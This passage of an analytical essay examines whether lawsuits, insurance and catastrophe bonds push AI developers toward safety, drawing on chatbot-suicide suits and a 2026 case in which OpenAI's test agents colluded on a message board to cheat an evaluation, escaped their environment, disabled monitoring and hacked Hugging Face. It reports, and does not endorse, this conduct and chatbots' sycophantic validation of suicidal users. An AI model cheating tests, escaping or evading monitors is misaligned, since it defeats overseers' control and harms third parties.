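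In November 2025 seven more families sued, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers. By February 2026 a California court was coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI. The plaintiffs object to what they call ChatGPT's "sycophantic design," meaning that it tends to agree with users and validate their beliefs, even when those users are delusional or suicidal. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in its court filings as a service, which could take it outside product liability law. With so many suits and so much other pressure, it is hard to link the November cases to any particular change in ChatGPT.

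The protections may also have left serious gaps. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls. His parents allege that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before his death and that nobody alerted them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). If they are right, OpenAI's changes had not fixed a failure that Garcia complained about at Character.AI in 2024.

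### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well they could hack. Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI preparing METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 had joined the attack. The most common reason for joining was to learn how the test was scored, according to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher.

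OpenAI already had monitors that might have stopped the agents. They read a model's written reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. The company ran them on many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not on these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A team at OpenAI had also noticed agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May.

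OpenAI could already be sued for negligence, but it still had not used its own monitors on some of its riskiest tests. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. The managers may also have failed to imagine an escape like this one, in which case a larger threat of liability might not have helped. But the case is discouraging, and it is the nearest thing to direct evidence on whether liability makes a frontier developer careful before an accident.

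According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI quickly paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks after the accident and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It extended monitoring to all such training and testing in which its more capable models use tools, and isolated its test environments more thoroughly. Staff who receive a severe alert must now pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI says the changes caused significant costs and delays.

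| Date in 2026 | OpenAI and its agents | State attorneys general |
|---|---|---|
| July 9–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face | |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| August, before the 24th | | A group of states demands answers and a halt to the tests |
| August 18 | OpenAI announces the training pause and new safeguards | |
| August 24 | | Alabama announces a subpoena |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report | |
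| September | | California announces an investigation and subpoenas OpenAI |
| September 20 | Another agent escapes, and OpenAI pauses training until October 1 | |
| November 16 | | California sues |
| November 18 | OpenAI publishes a fuller account of its safeguards | |

Fear of a lawsuit might have prompted OpenAI's changes, which it made three months before California sued. City & State PA (2026) reported in August that 15 states were calling for more transparency from OpenAI, and MLex (2026) reported that the states also demanded that it halt the tests until it could run them safely. But if the two-week pause was already over when OpenAI announced it on August 18, it had begun by about August 4, possibly before the states wrote to the company.

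OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the changes to the incident and to early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI also had a selfish reason to act, regardless of the law, because the agents had broken into its own research computers too.

OpenAI also changed its safeguards after the September escape. California alleges that the company noticed within minutes that an agent had left its test environment, but that the training run continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days. It now says that its system automatically pauses the work if a model reaches the internet, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens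 model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports. An automatic pause directly addresses the alleged delay, but California subpoenaed the company the same month, so the dates don't show how much the accident and the investigation each contributed to the change.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) came out two days after California sued. It describes training models without live internet access and introducing safety cases, which are written arguments that a model is safe enough to proceed. The suit may have influenced when OpenAI published this, but OpenAI couldn't have restructured its research systems in two days.

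Almost everything known about these changes comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood had agreed to study only what the agents did, not whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or its planned fixes were adequate. The September escape happened after the first round of fixes, so those fixes were incomplete.

### How to tell whether liability was responsible

If a company changed something after a legal ruling and nothing else had happened, liability would be the most plausible explanation. The coordinated ChatGPT cases could provide a test. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a product, OpenAI might soon make it less agreeable, even though users like being agreed with and no new scandal has broken. That would be much better evidence of liability's influence than the introduction of parental controls, which nearly everyone was demanding.

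Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic would also help show whether the lawsuit affected safety testing. Anthropic's models also escaped from internal testing and hacked companies, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78*, but California's suit is against OpenAI alone. If Anthropic has tightened its tests as much as OpenAI, the suit probably made little difference. If OpenAI tightens its tests more than Anthropic over the next year, the suit is more likely to be a cause, although OpenAI's more notorious accident could also explain the difference.

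The European Union's new product liability rules allow a third comparison, because some member states are late in adopting them. If a company protected chatbot users better in countries where they could sue more easily, it would be responding to liability. A company that made the same changes everywhere might also be responding to liability, since maintaining a single product is often simpler.

The best evidence would be a precaution that a company took before anyone was hurt, and documents showing that its managers weighed the cost of being sued. Lawsuits can force companies to hand over internal documents, so the current cases may produce such evidence.

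The lawsuits probably contributed to the protections for minors, since they kept the deaths in the news and gave officials something to act on. This effect differs from the one in economic models of liability, where a company takes care because it expects to pay damages. The changes after the Hugging Face attack seem to be mostly a response to the attack itself.

### What insurers have asked for

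Insurers could in principle demand changes without waiting for a court. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, has written a certification standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Insurers that sell AI-specific policies often run simulations to see how likely a system is to make errors before they agree to cover it. This amounts to an audit of the technology, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times. But testing makes a system safer only if the insurer requires the company to fix the problems found, or charges more if the company doesn't.

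Brokers and insurers told the Journal that they could make safety measures a condition of coverage, but the story gives no example of a frontier developer that changed a practice to satisfy an insurer. The largest developers have ordinary liability and cyber policies. Insurers are also selling them specialty AI policies, partly to reassure regulators and investors, but the story doesn't name the buyers. The largest developers want billions of dollars of coverage, far more than insurers offer. A developer that dislikes the conditions on a small policy can easily go without it.

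That could change if OpenAI and Anthropic go public as planned. Even a small insurance policy shows investors that an outsider has examined the company and is willing to risk some money on it, so an insurer's refusal to cover the company would be embarrassing.

Insurers have more influence over businesses that build products on other companies' models. Many of these businesses are small enough to need the cover, especially as exclusions spread. An insurer might require a bank to limit which accounts its AI agent can open, or to have a person approve large payments. The bank can do both, but it can't retrain the model. If insurers charged more for products built on one developer's models, customers would have a reason to switch, and the developer might respond. But higher premiums for these products would do nothing about accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a developer's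 own tests.

The insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover falls under policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude it. An insurer that wasn't thinking about AI when it sold a policy is unlikely to have asked for precautions against AI risks.

### Disclosure under the threat of lawsuits

Lawyers in cyber insurance cases often discourage investigators from writing anything down, but OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the Hugging Face attack two days after Alabama announced its subpoena. The report showed that the company had missed several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what the agents did, including their written reasoning. METR says that, apart from exceptions it noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to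 METR's conclusions.

However, OpenAI asked the outsiders to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the warnings in May and June, as well as the break-in at OpenAI's own systems, which continued after July 13. Evidence from those periods would show most clearly whether the company had been careless.

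California alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told the state's investigators about more than 80. The state also says the company hasn't answered detailed questions about such incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and has been transparent about its investigation.

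This doesn't prove that fear of lawsuits made OpenAI withhold information. Some of the unreported incidents may have been trivial, and a company might keep others quiet out of embarrassment or to avoid revealing a security flaw. Legal pressure has also led to disclosure, since the public learned from the lawsuit that there had been more than 50 further incidents.

But California has already used OpenAI's openness against it. The state's complaint cites the company's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Lawyers at other developers have probably noticed, and if those companies publish less after their next accident than OpenAI did in August, the suit will be one likely reason.

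David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a White House AI task force, has suggested that insurers could sometimes use an internal safety report to deny directors and officers the coverage that protects them from personal liability. He thinks this would give executives a stronger reason to follow a voluntary safety agreement, but it could also discourage them from having such reports written.

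## Whether the sums are large enough to change a developer's decisions

A developer could weigh its expected costs as economists assume and still not change its decisions if those costs are small compared with what it gains by moving fast. Until recently, outsiders had to guess at both the costs and the gains. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it had to publish a prospectus describing its revenue, spending, lawsuits and concerns about insurance. OpenAI hasn't gone public yet, so its figures come from press reports about what it tells investors.

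### What developers earn and what they have paid

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*. Its net loss for the first nine months of the year was $104 billion, but Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that about $94.3 billion of this was an accounting charge. The charge arose because investors held notes that they could convert into shares, and the notes became more valuable as Anthropic did. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that at the end of June the company still had most of the money it had ever raised.

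OpenAI is much shorter of cash. It expects to burn $45 billion this year, on revenue of about $35 billion, and another $40 billion next year, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). It has given investors more time to join a $20 billion funding round. Estimates of its third-quarter operating loss range from $10.9 billion, in *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (PYMNTS, 2026), to $13.5 billion including stock-based pay (Dina, 2026).

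| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9–13.5 billion |
| Cash | $131.7 billion in hand in June, including short-term investments | Expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 |
| Valuation | $1.63 trillion on December 3 | $1.25 trillion sought in the current funding round |
| Settlement over pirated books | $1.5 billion | Not a party |
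| Penalties in California's suit | Not a party | $2,500 per defendant for each violation |
| Insurance | Did not fully pay for the settlement | Up to $300 million for AI risks, a disputed figure from 2025 |

The market value for Anthropic comes from CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* and seems to count only existing shares. Adding employees' stock options and similar claims would raise the figure by about a third, judging from the two valuations that Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* gives for the day of the share sale.

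Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement did not involve an accident, but it is the largest payment in the table and shows how quickly a fixed sum loses its deterrent effect as a developer's revenue grows. When a judge first approved it in September 2025, it was about a third of Anthropic's revenue for that year, which was $4.6 billion according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in $1.5 billion every eight days. The company paid $300 million of the settlement in 2025 and still owed $1.2 billion the following June, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead*, which also lists pending claims from music publishers, Canadian newspapers and others.

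Future liabilities could be much larger. Insurers that specialize in AI told the Wall Street Journal, in the story that Hindustan Times republished, that the biggest AI companies are building up potential liabilities of tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. These insurers sell cover, so they have an interest in high estimates, and their figures are for what the companies could owe, which may be more than they are likely to owe.

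Most fines are tiny compared with a large developer's revenue. At $2,500 per violation, a court that counted each of the 80 or so escapes California alleges as one violation would fine each defendant about $200,000, which OpenAI takes in every three minutes. If the court instead counted each misled Californian as a violation, the fine for misleading a million people would be $2.5 billion. California's transparency law for large developers caps its penalties at $1 million.

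The European Union's AI Act is tougher, with fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. A percentage cap also rises with a company's revenue, unlike a fixed one.

Shareholders could lose much more from a fall in the share price than from any of these penalties. On December 3 alone, Anthropic's market value rose by about $140 billion, more than 90 times the settlement. A serious accident could presumably reduce it by as much, so managers who own shares have reason to worry about accidents whatever the courts do. But the shares had fallen by more than a third from their first-day high within a week and then recovered completely, so only a large accident would stand out against such swings.

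### How much cover insurers will sell

The best-known figure for a developer's insurance comes from an October 2025 report in the Financial Times, which Dey (2025) summarized for Reuters. People familiar with OpenAI's policy said it covered emerging AI risks up to $300 million, though another person said the figure was significantly lower. They all agreed that the coverage fell far short of what OpenAI might need if it lost several multibillion-dollar lawsuits.

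Munich Re, a German company that mainly insures other insurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the largest developers would happily buy billions of dollars of cover, but "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth." Trout estimated that a company could assemble about $20 billion by combining policies. Even if the $300 million figure for OpenAI's cover is right, OpenAI had only 1.5% of the amount Trout estimated.

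Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, National Law Review reports. Companies include such warnings partly so that shareholders can't later claim they weren't told of the risks, so this is weak evidence on its own. But brokers say similar things. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said the industry could handle a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims arising together, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. A fault in one widely used model could produce many claims at once.

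A policy with a high limit may also fail to cover the accidents that matter most. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes AI policies that cover only a model the customer has declared in advance, used for its declared purpose. Other policies exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Nobody can fully explain how a frontier model works, and OpenAI's agents were not serving their declared purpose when they attacked Hugging Face.

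Insurers are excluding AI from ordinary policies. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. They apply to general liability policies, which businesses buy to cover claims for injury and property damage. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury," a category that includes defamation. The other two remove only part of that cover, as National Law Review explains. Some insurers want broader exclusions. W.R. Berkley, for example, proposed one for any claim resulting from any use of AI.

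By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states. But filing an exclusion only gives an insurer the option of using it, and Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited. AIG told the Journal that it adopts Verisk's forms automatically, as is common in the industry.

Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, is trying to stop the exclusions from spreading. Nick Studer, who runs its broking business, wrote to leading insurers in October that the exclusions would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes over what policies cover. Marsh will advise clients to leave insurers that impose them. Marsh earns its money from arranging insurance, so it would lose from a shrinking market, but insurers have reason to take its threat seriously because it controls so much business. Some insurers will probably cover AI and charge for it,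 if only to win the customers their competitors turn away.

Exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they could also increase the pressure on developers. A bank that can't insure its AI agent has to bear the losses itself or persuade the developer to promise to pay them, which is called an indemnity. Anthropic's prospectus discloses indemnities with no upper limit, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. A developer that has promised to pay its customers' losses has a direct reason to prevent them. But these indemnities don't cover third parties like Hugging Face.

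### What a $20 billion policy would change

Suppose insurers did offer a developer $20 billion of cover. In the example from the first section, a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm, and a safety measure costing $200 million a year would halve that chance. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. The measure reduces it to $100 million. It also cuts the developer's own expected losses by $50 million, because an accident this large would use up the policy and then bankrupt the company. The total saving is $150 million, which is less than the measure costs, so the developer still doesn't buy it.

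| Policy limit | Saving in premium | Saving in own expected loss | Total saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | None | $50 million | $50 million |
| $50 million | $0.25 million | $50 million | $50.25 million |
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $50 million | $51.5 million |
| $20 billion | $100 million | $50 million | $150 million |
| $30 billion | $150 million | $50 million | $200 million |
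| $100 billion | $500 million | None | $500 million |

Insurance policies of the size now on sale make almost no difference to the developer's decision. The developer breaks even on the safety measure with $30 billion of cover, and with full cover the measure is clearly worth much more than it costs.

These figures assume strict liability. Under a negligence rule, the $20 billion policy could be large enough to change the developer's decision if courts treated the measure as part of reasonable care. A developer that adopted the measure would then owe nothing after an accident, so it would save the full $200 million premium and all $100 million of its own expected loss, which together are more than the measure costs. But a court is unlikely to demand a precaution it has never heard of, and developers are still working out what the standard precautions should be.

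The figures also depend on the insurer being able to tell whether the developer has adopted the measure. If it can't, the premium stays at $200 million either way, and the developer is back to saving $50 million.

### Paying out of their own funds

The developer in the example is poor by current standards. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, and before it raised the price of its shares, it expected another $84.6 billion from the November sale. A company with that much money could pay for a $100 billion accident. The safety measure would save it $500 million a year in expected losses, so it would have reason to spend the $200 million even without insurance.

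This is a big change since 2025, when Trout thought that even a $20 billion bill might force Anthropic to turn to its investors. It weakens the argument that the richest startups are judgment-proof, at least for accidents below about $100 billion. However, Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing, of which $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. After a catastrophe, victims would compete with those suppliers for the company's money just as its customers were leaving.

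OpenAI would find a large bill much harder to pay. A $20 billion judgment would equal the entire funding round it is struggling to complete, and borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies.

Both companies have explored self-insurance, which means paying for losses with their own money. According to the Financial Times report, Anthropic was partly using its own funds for potential settlements. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money and had discussed forming a captive insurer.

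Self-insurance avoids moral hazard, whereas buying insurance might make Anthropic less careful about accidents it can easily afford. The disadvantage is that no outsider inspects the company or can refuse to cover it, even if it sets up a captive insurer.

A captive doesn't necessarily put more money at stake, either. If the developer in the example moved $5 billion of its $10 billion into a captive, it would still have $10 billion to lose, and the safety measure would still save it only $50 million. A law that required $5 billion of insurance and accepted the captive would therefore not change the developer's incentive. This is why Trout wants any mandate to exclude "pure" captives, which insure only their owners.

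The calculation is different for a company that is about to spend its money. If OpenAI puts cash into a captive insurer and can't withdraw it, OpenAI can't spend it on chips next year, so it should still be there when victims claim it. For a company burning $45 billion a year, such a captive would therefore strengthen the incentive to take care as well as protect victims.

### The price of being late

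The safety measure discussed so far costs $200 million in direct spending, but the most expensive precautions are often delays. In October 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales projected over a year) rose from $71 billion to $81 billion. If growth continued at that pace, a delay that set the whole business back by a month would reduce its revenue by about $830 million in every following month, or $10 billion over a year.

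Most delays would cost far less than that, because a developer keeps selling its existing models while it tests the next one, and it would have spent much of the lost revenue on computing. But even a tenth of that amount is $1 billion, twice what the safety measure saves under full cover. If investors thought a delay had cut Anthropic's long-run value by 0.1%, its shareholders would lose $1.6 billion.

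The company could also pay the premium and carry on. In the example, full cover without the measure costs $1 billion a year, a little over 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue. A premium slows a developer down only if slowing down would cut the premium by more than the delay costs.

Anthropic's prospectus warns that delaying or restricting a model for further testing could hurt the company's competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In thezvi's reading, the company's core plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A developer that believes this will see a few months' lead as worth far more than any premium an insurer is likely to charge, even if it overestimates what the lead is worth.

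Money troubles can make the temptation stronger, and Trout lists financial distress among the things that can distort a company's safety decisions. OpenAI needs investors' money to keep going, and has told them that it expects revenue to triple next year, to about $105 billion. A company that will fail without rapid growth has little more to lose from an accident that would also make it fail.

A charge on every developer would slow development more than a lawsuit against one of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly, but thezvi takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't do so alone. If its competitors also had to pay for the risk of moving fast, and slowed down as a result, Anthropic would lose less by waiting, though competitors beyond the reach of the law would still gain.

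### When a small charge is enough

Small charges can still make cheap precautions worthwhile. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. At that rate, monitoring a tenth of its computing would cost about $360 million a year, and monitoring only the riskiest hundredth would cost about $36 million. If the cheaper option halved the risk in the example, the developer would save $50 million, which is more than the monitoring would cost, even without insurance.

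An insurer with a small policy could therefore help by finding a $36 million version of a $360 million precaution. The developer could find it too, but OpenAI already had suitable monitors in July and wasn't running them on the tests that went wrong, so a reminder from outside might have helped much more than a discount.

An insurer has much more power over a company that can't do business without cover. About 250 customers spend $10 million or more a year with Anthropic. Bloomberg Law suggests that companies using AI could require their suppliers to carry insurance. If all 250 did, losing its insurance would put at least $2.5 billion of Anthropic's annual revenue at risk, even if the policy paid out no more than $50 million. Anthropic would then have reason to accept almost any condition that cost less than that revenue.

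Lenders could make the same demand, since both companies plan to borrow to fund their growth. Executives might also care about charges too small to matter much to the company. Anthropic's prospectus discloses the rising cost of directors' and officers' insurance.

Customers who require insurance can easily check that a developer has a policy, but not how carefully the insurer examined the developer before selling it. A developer that needs a certificate for its customers would prefer the insurer that asks the fewest questions, and cyber insurers competing for business mostly settled for questionnaires. A government that required insurance for training frontier models could set minimum standards for insurers' inspections, but it would also have to make sure someone could sell enough cover.

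### Borrowing from investors

Weil and a co-author, Reti, propose raising the money outside the insurance industry through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Under their proposal, which AI Frontiers published in January 2026, investors put up money that they may lose if a defined AI disaster happens, and the developer pays them every year in return. Part of the payment is a surcharge that depends on an independent rating of the developer's safety.

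Investors in these bonds usually want several times what they expect to lose. Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2% a year and add four to six times that, so the developer pays 10% to 14% of the money invested each year. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, together they could raise $350 million to $500 million. Reti and Weil see this as a starting point and think the market could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

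The bonds' high price increases the developer's reward for reducing risk. In the running example, where the risk is 1% a year, the same formula gives a payment of 5% to 7%. The safety measure would halve the risk and therefore the payment, saving the developer $25 million to $35 million a year for every $1 billion of bonds, compared with $5 million for every $1 billion of insurance sold at its expected cost. The developer would need only about $4 billion to $6 billion of bonds to make the $200 million measure worthwhile, rather than $30 billion of insurance.

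That is still roughly as much for one developer as Reti and Weil hope to raise for the whole industry. Few developers would volunteer to pay five to seven times the expected loss, so a law would probably have to make them. The result also depends on investors believing that the measure works and cutting their price in full. Reti and Weil would base this judgment on the safety rating, which would build on the work of evaluators such as METR. Evaluators can look for dangers they know about, but nobody has yet shown that their ratings predict which developer will have a disaster.

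Reti and Weil also point out that investors like hurricane bonds because a hurricane in Florida has little effect on the stock market. An AI disaster would probably sink AI shares on the same day, so investors would lose money on both the bonds and the shares. They suggest that buyers could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks, but this costs money, and investors would want the developer to pay for it.

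The disaster that triggers payment is also hard to define. If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. It could instead pay after a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources. That would be quicker, but the developer might be the only one able to detect the event, and it would have a reason not to look. A third version would pay once losses across the industry passed a threshold. Nobody would have to prove which developer was to blame, but careful developers would help pay for accidents caused by careless ones.

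Reti and Weil say that if investors refused to buy the bonds at a plausible price, this would suggest that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might refuse only because they didn't know how to estimate the risk, or didn't want another asset that would collapse along with their technology shares.

### The government as insurer of last resort

Some people in the industry want the US government to stand behind developers' liability, according to the Journal's story. The government can pay more than any private insurer, and it has taken on comparable risks before. It once promised to cover part of the cost of a nuclear accident, and it stepped in after insurers withdrew from terrorism cover in 2001.

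The effect on safety would depend on what the government charged. Suppose the developer in the example has its $20 billion policy and the government covers everything above that for free. The developer's own $10 billion is no longer at risk, so adopting the safety measure saves it only $100 million in premium, rather than the $150 million it would have saved without the government's help. The free guarantee ensures that victims are paid, but it makes the developer less likely to take care.

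If the government charged for covering the remaining $80 billion, the developer would pay $800 million a year, or $400 million with the measure. Including the saving on its private policy, the measure would save the developer $500 million a year, the same as with full private insurance, so the developer would buy it.

The government would find it as hard as a private insurer to work out the right price. It could force developers to hand over information, which an insurer can't, but developers would lobby it for a discount. If every developer paid the same premium, none would have a reason to be safer than the others, however large the premium was.

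Developers may already be counting on a government bailout, which amounts to a free guarantee. Trout calls the carelessness that comes from this expectation "charity hazard". Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments, so its collapse would hurt cloud companies, chip suppliers and their lenders, and a government might well decide to rescue it. To the extent that managers expect a rescue, an official guarantee that developers pay for would be an improvement. There is no good evidence of how much they expect one.

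A government that couldn't set a sensible price for its guarantee could at least make the developer lose its own money first. In the example, the government would pay only after the $20 billion policy and the developer's $10 billion were gone. The developer would then save $150 million by adopting the measure, the same as with no guarantee. Taxpayers would compensate the victims, and the guarantee wouldn't change how careful the developer is.

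## How companies in other industries restructured to escape liability

These calculations assume that the company facing the claims also has the money to pay them, but companies can restructure so that it doesn't. In the first section's example, moving the riskiest work into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets cut the value of a safety measure from $50 million a year to $5 million. Oil, chemical and manufacturing companies have had the same incentive for decades, and economists have tried to measure how often they act on it.

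### Small firms in dangerous industries

Workers who breathe in a carcinogen such as asbestos may not sue until decades later. In the meantime, their employer can move the dangerous part of its production to a separate small company with little money. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins looked for signs of this in the rate at which small firms entered different American industries between 1967 and 1980. They argue that a change in liability law in the early 1970s gave companies a reason to spin off hazardous work.

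One study measured an industry's danger by how often its workers were exposed to proven or suspected carcinogens. It found that after potential liability rose sharply, more small firms entered the more dangerous industries. Its usually quoted estimate is that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations by about 20%.

That would be a very large effect, and the study's design can't fully support it. Ringleb and Wiggins counted small firms entering hazardous industries but didn't observe large firms handing work over to them. Small firms may also have multiplied in these industries partly because inspectors from the federal workplace safety and environmental agencies created in 1970 gave them less attention. A 1992 follow-up by Barney, Edwards and Ringleb found more direct evidence that companies in hazardous industries had stopped doing some stages of production themselves,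 but it used the same data.

Small firms might also have taken over without any large company divesting anything. Van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997), in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity*, show how small firms could take over just by charging less. Suppose every oil tanker is worth $50 million and has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 billion spill. A company with ten ships and no other assets can lose $500 million in a spill, so its expected damages are $5 million a year for each ship. A company with only one ship can lose $50 million, so its expected damages are $500,000 a year. It can charge $4.5 million a year less for its ship and make the same profit per ship.

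In this example, the larger company can compete only if its size makes each of its ships ten times less likely to cause a spill. According to van 't Veld and colleagues, liability is sure to do good in industries where size brings safety gains that large. In other industries, it may favor small companies that can't pay for their accidents, and it could even do more harm than good if those companies are less efficient or have more accidents than the ones they replace.

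Evidence from pollution law is more reassuring. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 2002) compared, over time, American states that made polluters strictly liable for hazardous waste with states that didn't. Strict liability reduced the number and severity of accidental releases. Small firms may have specialized in riskier processes because they had less to lose, but the number of small firms didn't necessarily grow.

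Alberini and Austin found a benefit from strict liability only after a statistical correction. States with many spills may be more likely to adopt strict liability, which would make the law look useless or even harmful in a simple comparison. The finding is therefore only as reliable as their model of why states adopted the law. Their study is still the more useful one for judging liability as a whole, because it measures accidents. The law seems to have reduced pollution even though some companies seem to have found a way around it.

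### Oil tankers

In 1990 Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act, which in effect removed the dollar limits on what a company could owe for a spill. Companies started to rearrange themselves as soon as they saw it coming, according to *Wall Street Journal* reports from 1990 and 1991 that van 't Veld and colleagues cite:

- Royal Dutch/Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would cut back on bringing oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. The Danish shipping company A.P. Moeller soon did the same.
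- Refiners had usually taken ownership of oil at the seller's port. Some now refused to own it until it reached their plants.
- Kyle McAlister, a Texas oil trader, offered to own the oil during the voyage for at least 10 cents a barrel, or $100,000 for a million-barrel cargo.
- Some shippers prepared to put each of their tankers into a separate company. Others moved oil onto small ferry ships so that their large tankers never entered American waters.

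Someone would take on unlimited liability for ten cents a barrel only if they thought a major spill was extremely unlikely or didn't expect to pay for one in full.

Companies with only one ship owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991, according to a 1995 study by Ketkar. Ten of those eleven years came before the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and shipowners also use single-ship companies to stop the creditors of one ship from seizing another. The figures are therefore better evidence that splitting up a fleet was already normal than that the Act caused it, which is how they are often read.

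The departure of Shell, Elf and Moeller may have mattered more. If companies with less to lose carried the oil instead, the Act weakened the incentive it was supposed to strengthen. The news reports don't show who replaced the three companies or whether the replacements had more accidents.

### Companies that grew instead

Some companies respond to liability by getting bigger. In *Growing Out of Trouble*, Gormley and Matsa (2011) studied 2,209 firms whose workers were already using one of 121 chemicals when scientists identified it as a carcinogen between 1980 and 2006. The firms hadn't chosen the timing of the discovery and had looked much like other firms beforehand, so later differences between the two groups were probably due to the discovery.

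Within a few years, the exposed firms were about 10% larger than the others. Those at high risk of bankruptcy grew by 38% to 48% more than similar firms, while those at low risk showed no extra growth. At least half of the growth came from acquisitions, often of large, cash-rich businesses in unrelated industries. Such growth gives victims more assets to claim, which is the opposite of making a company judgment-proof.

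Shareholders seem to have disliked these acquisitions. The exposed firms paid higher premiums for the businesses they bought, and their share prices did worse when they announced the deals. Gormley and Matsa think many managers were protecting themselves, since a manager loses a job if the company fails, while a shareholder with a varied portfolio loses only a small part of it. Firms whose shareholders had more control didn't grow, and instead paid more money out to them.

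Those payouts are a less visible way to avoid liability, because victims can't easily recover money that has already left the company. They also matter to the first section's argument that a judgment-proof company may spend freely on safety because victims would otherwise take the money. Van 't Veld and colleagues reply that a company run for its shareholders would pay out spare cash as dividends before victims could take it, so every dollar spent on safety is a dollar its owners could have had.

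Gormley and Matsa's results are compatible with those of Ringleb and Wiggins, who studied new small firms in an earlier period. An existing company could sell a dangerous process to a small firm and then buy a food business. But Gormley and Matsa's study makes it hard to believe that companies usually respond to a new liability by breaking up.

### The Bestfoods ruling

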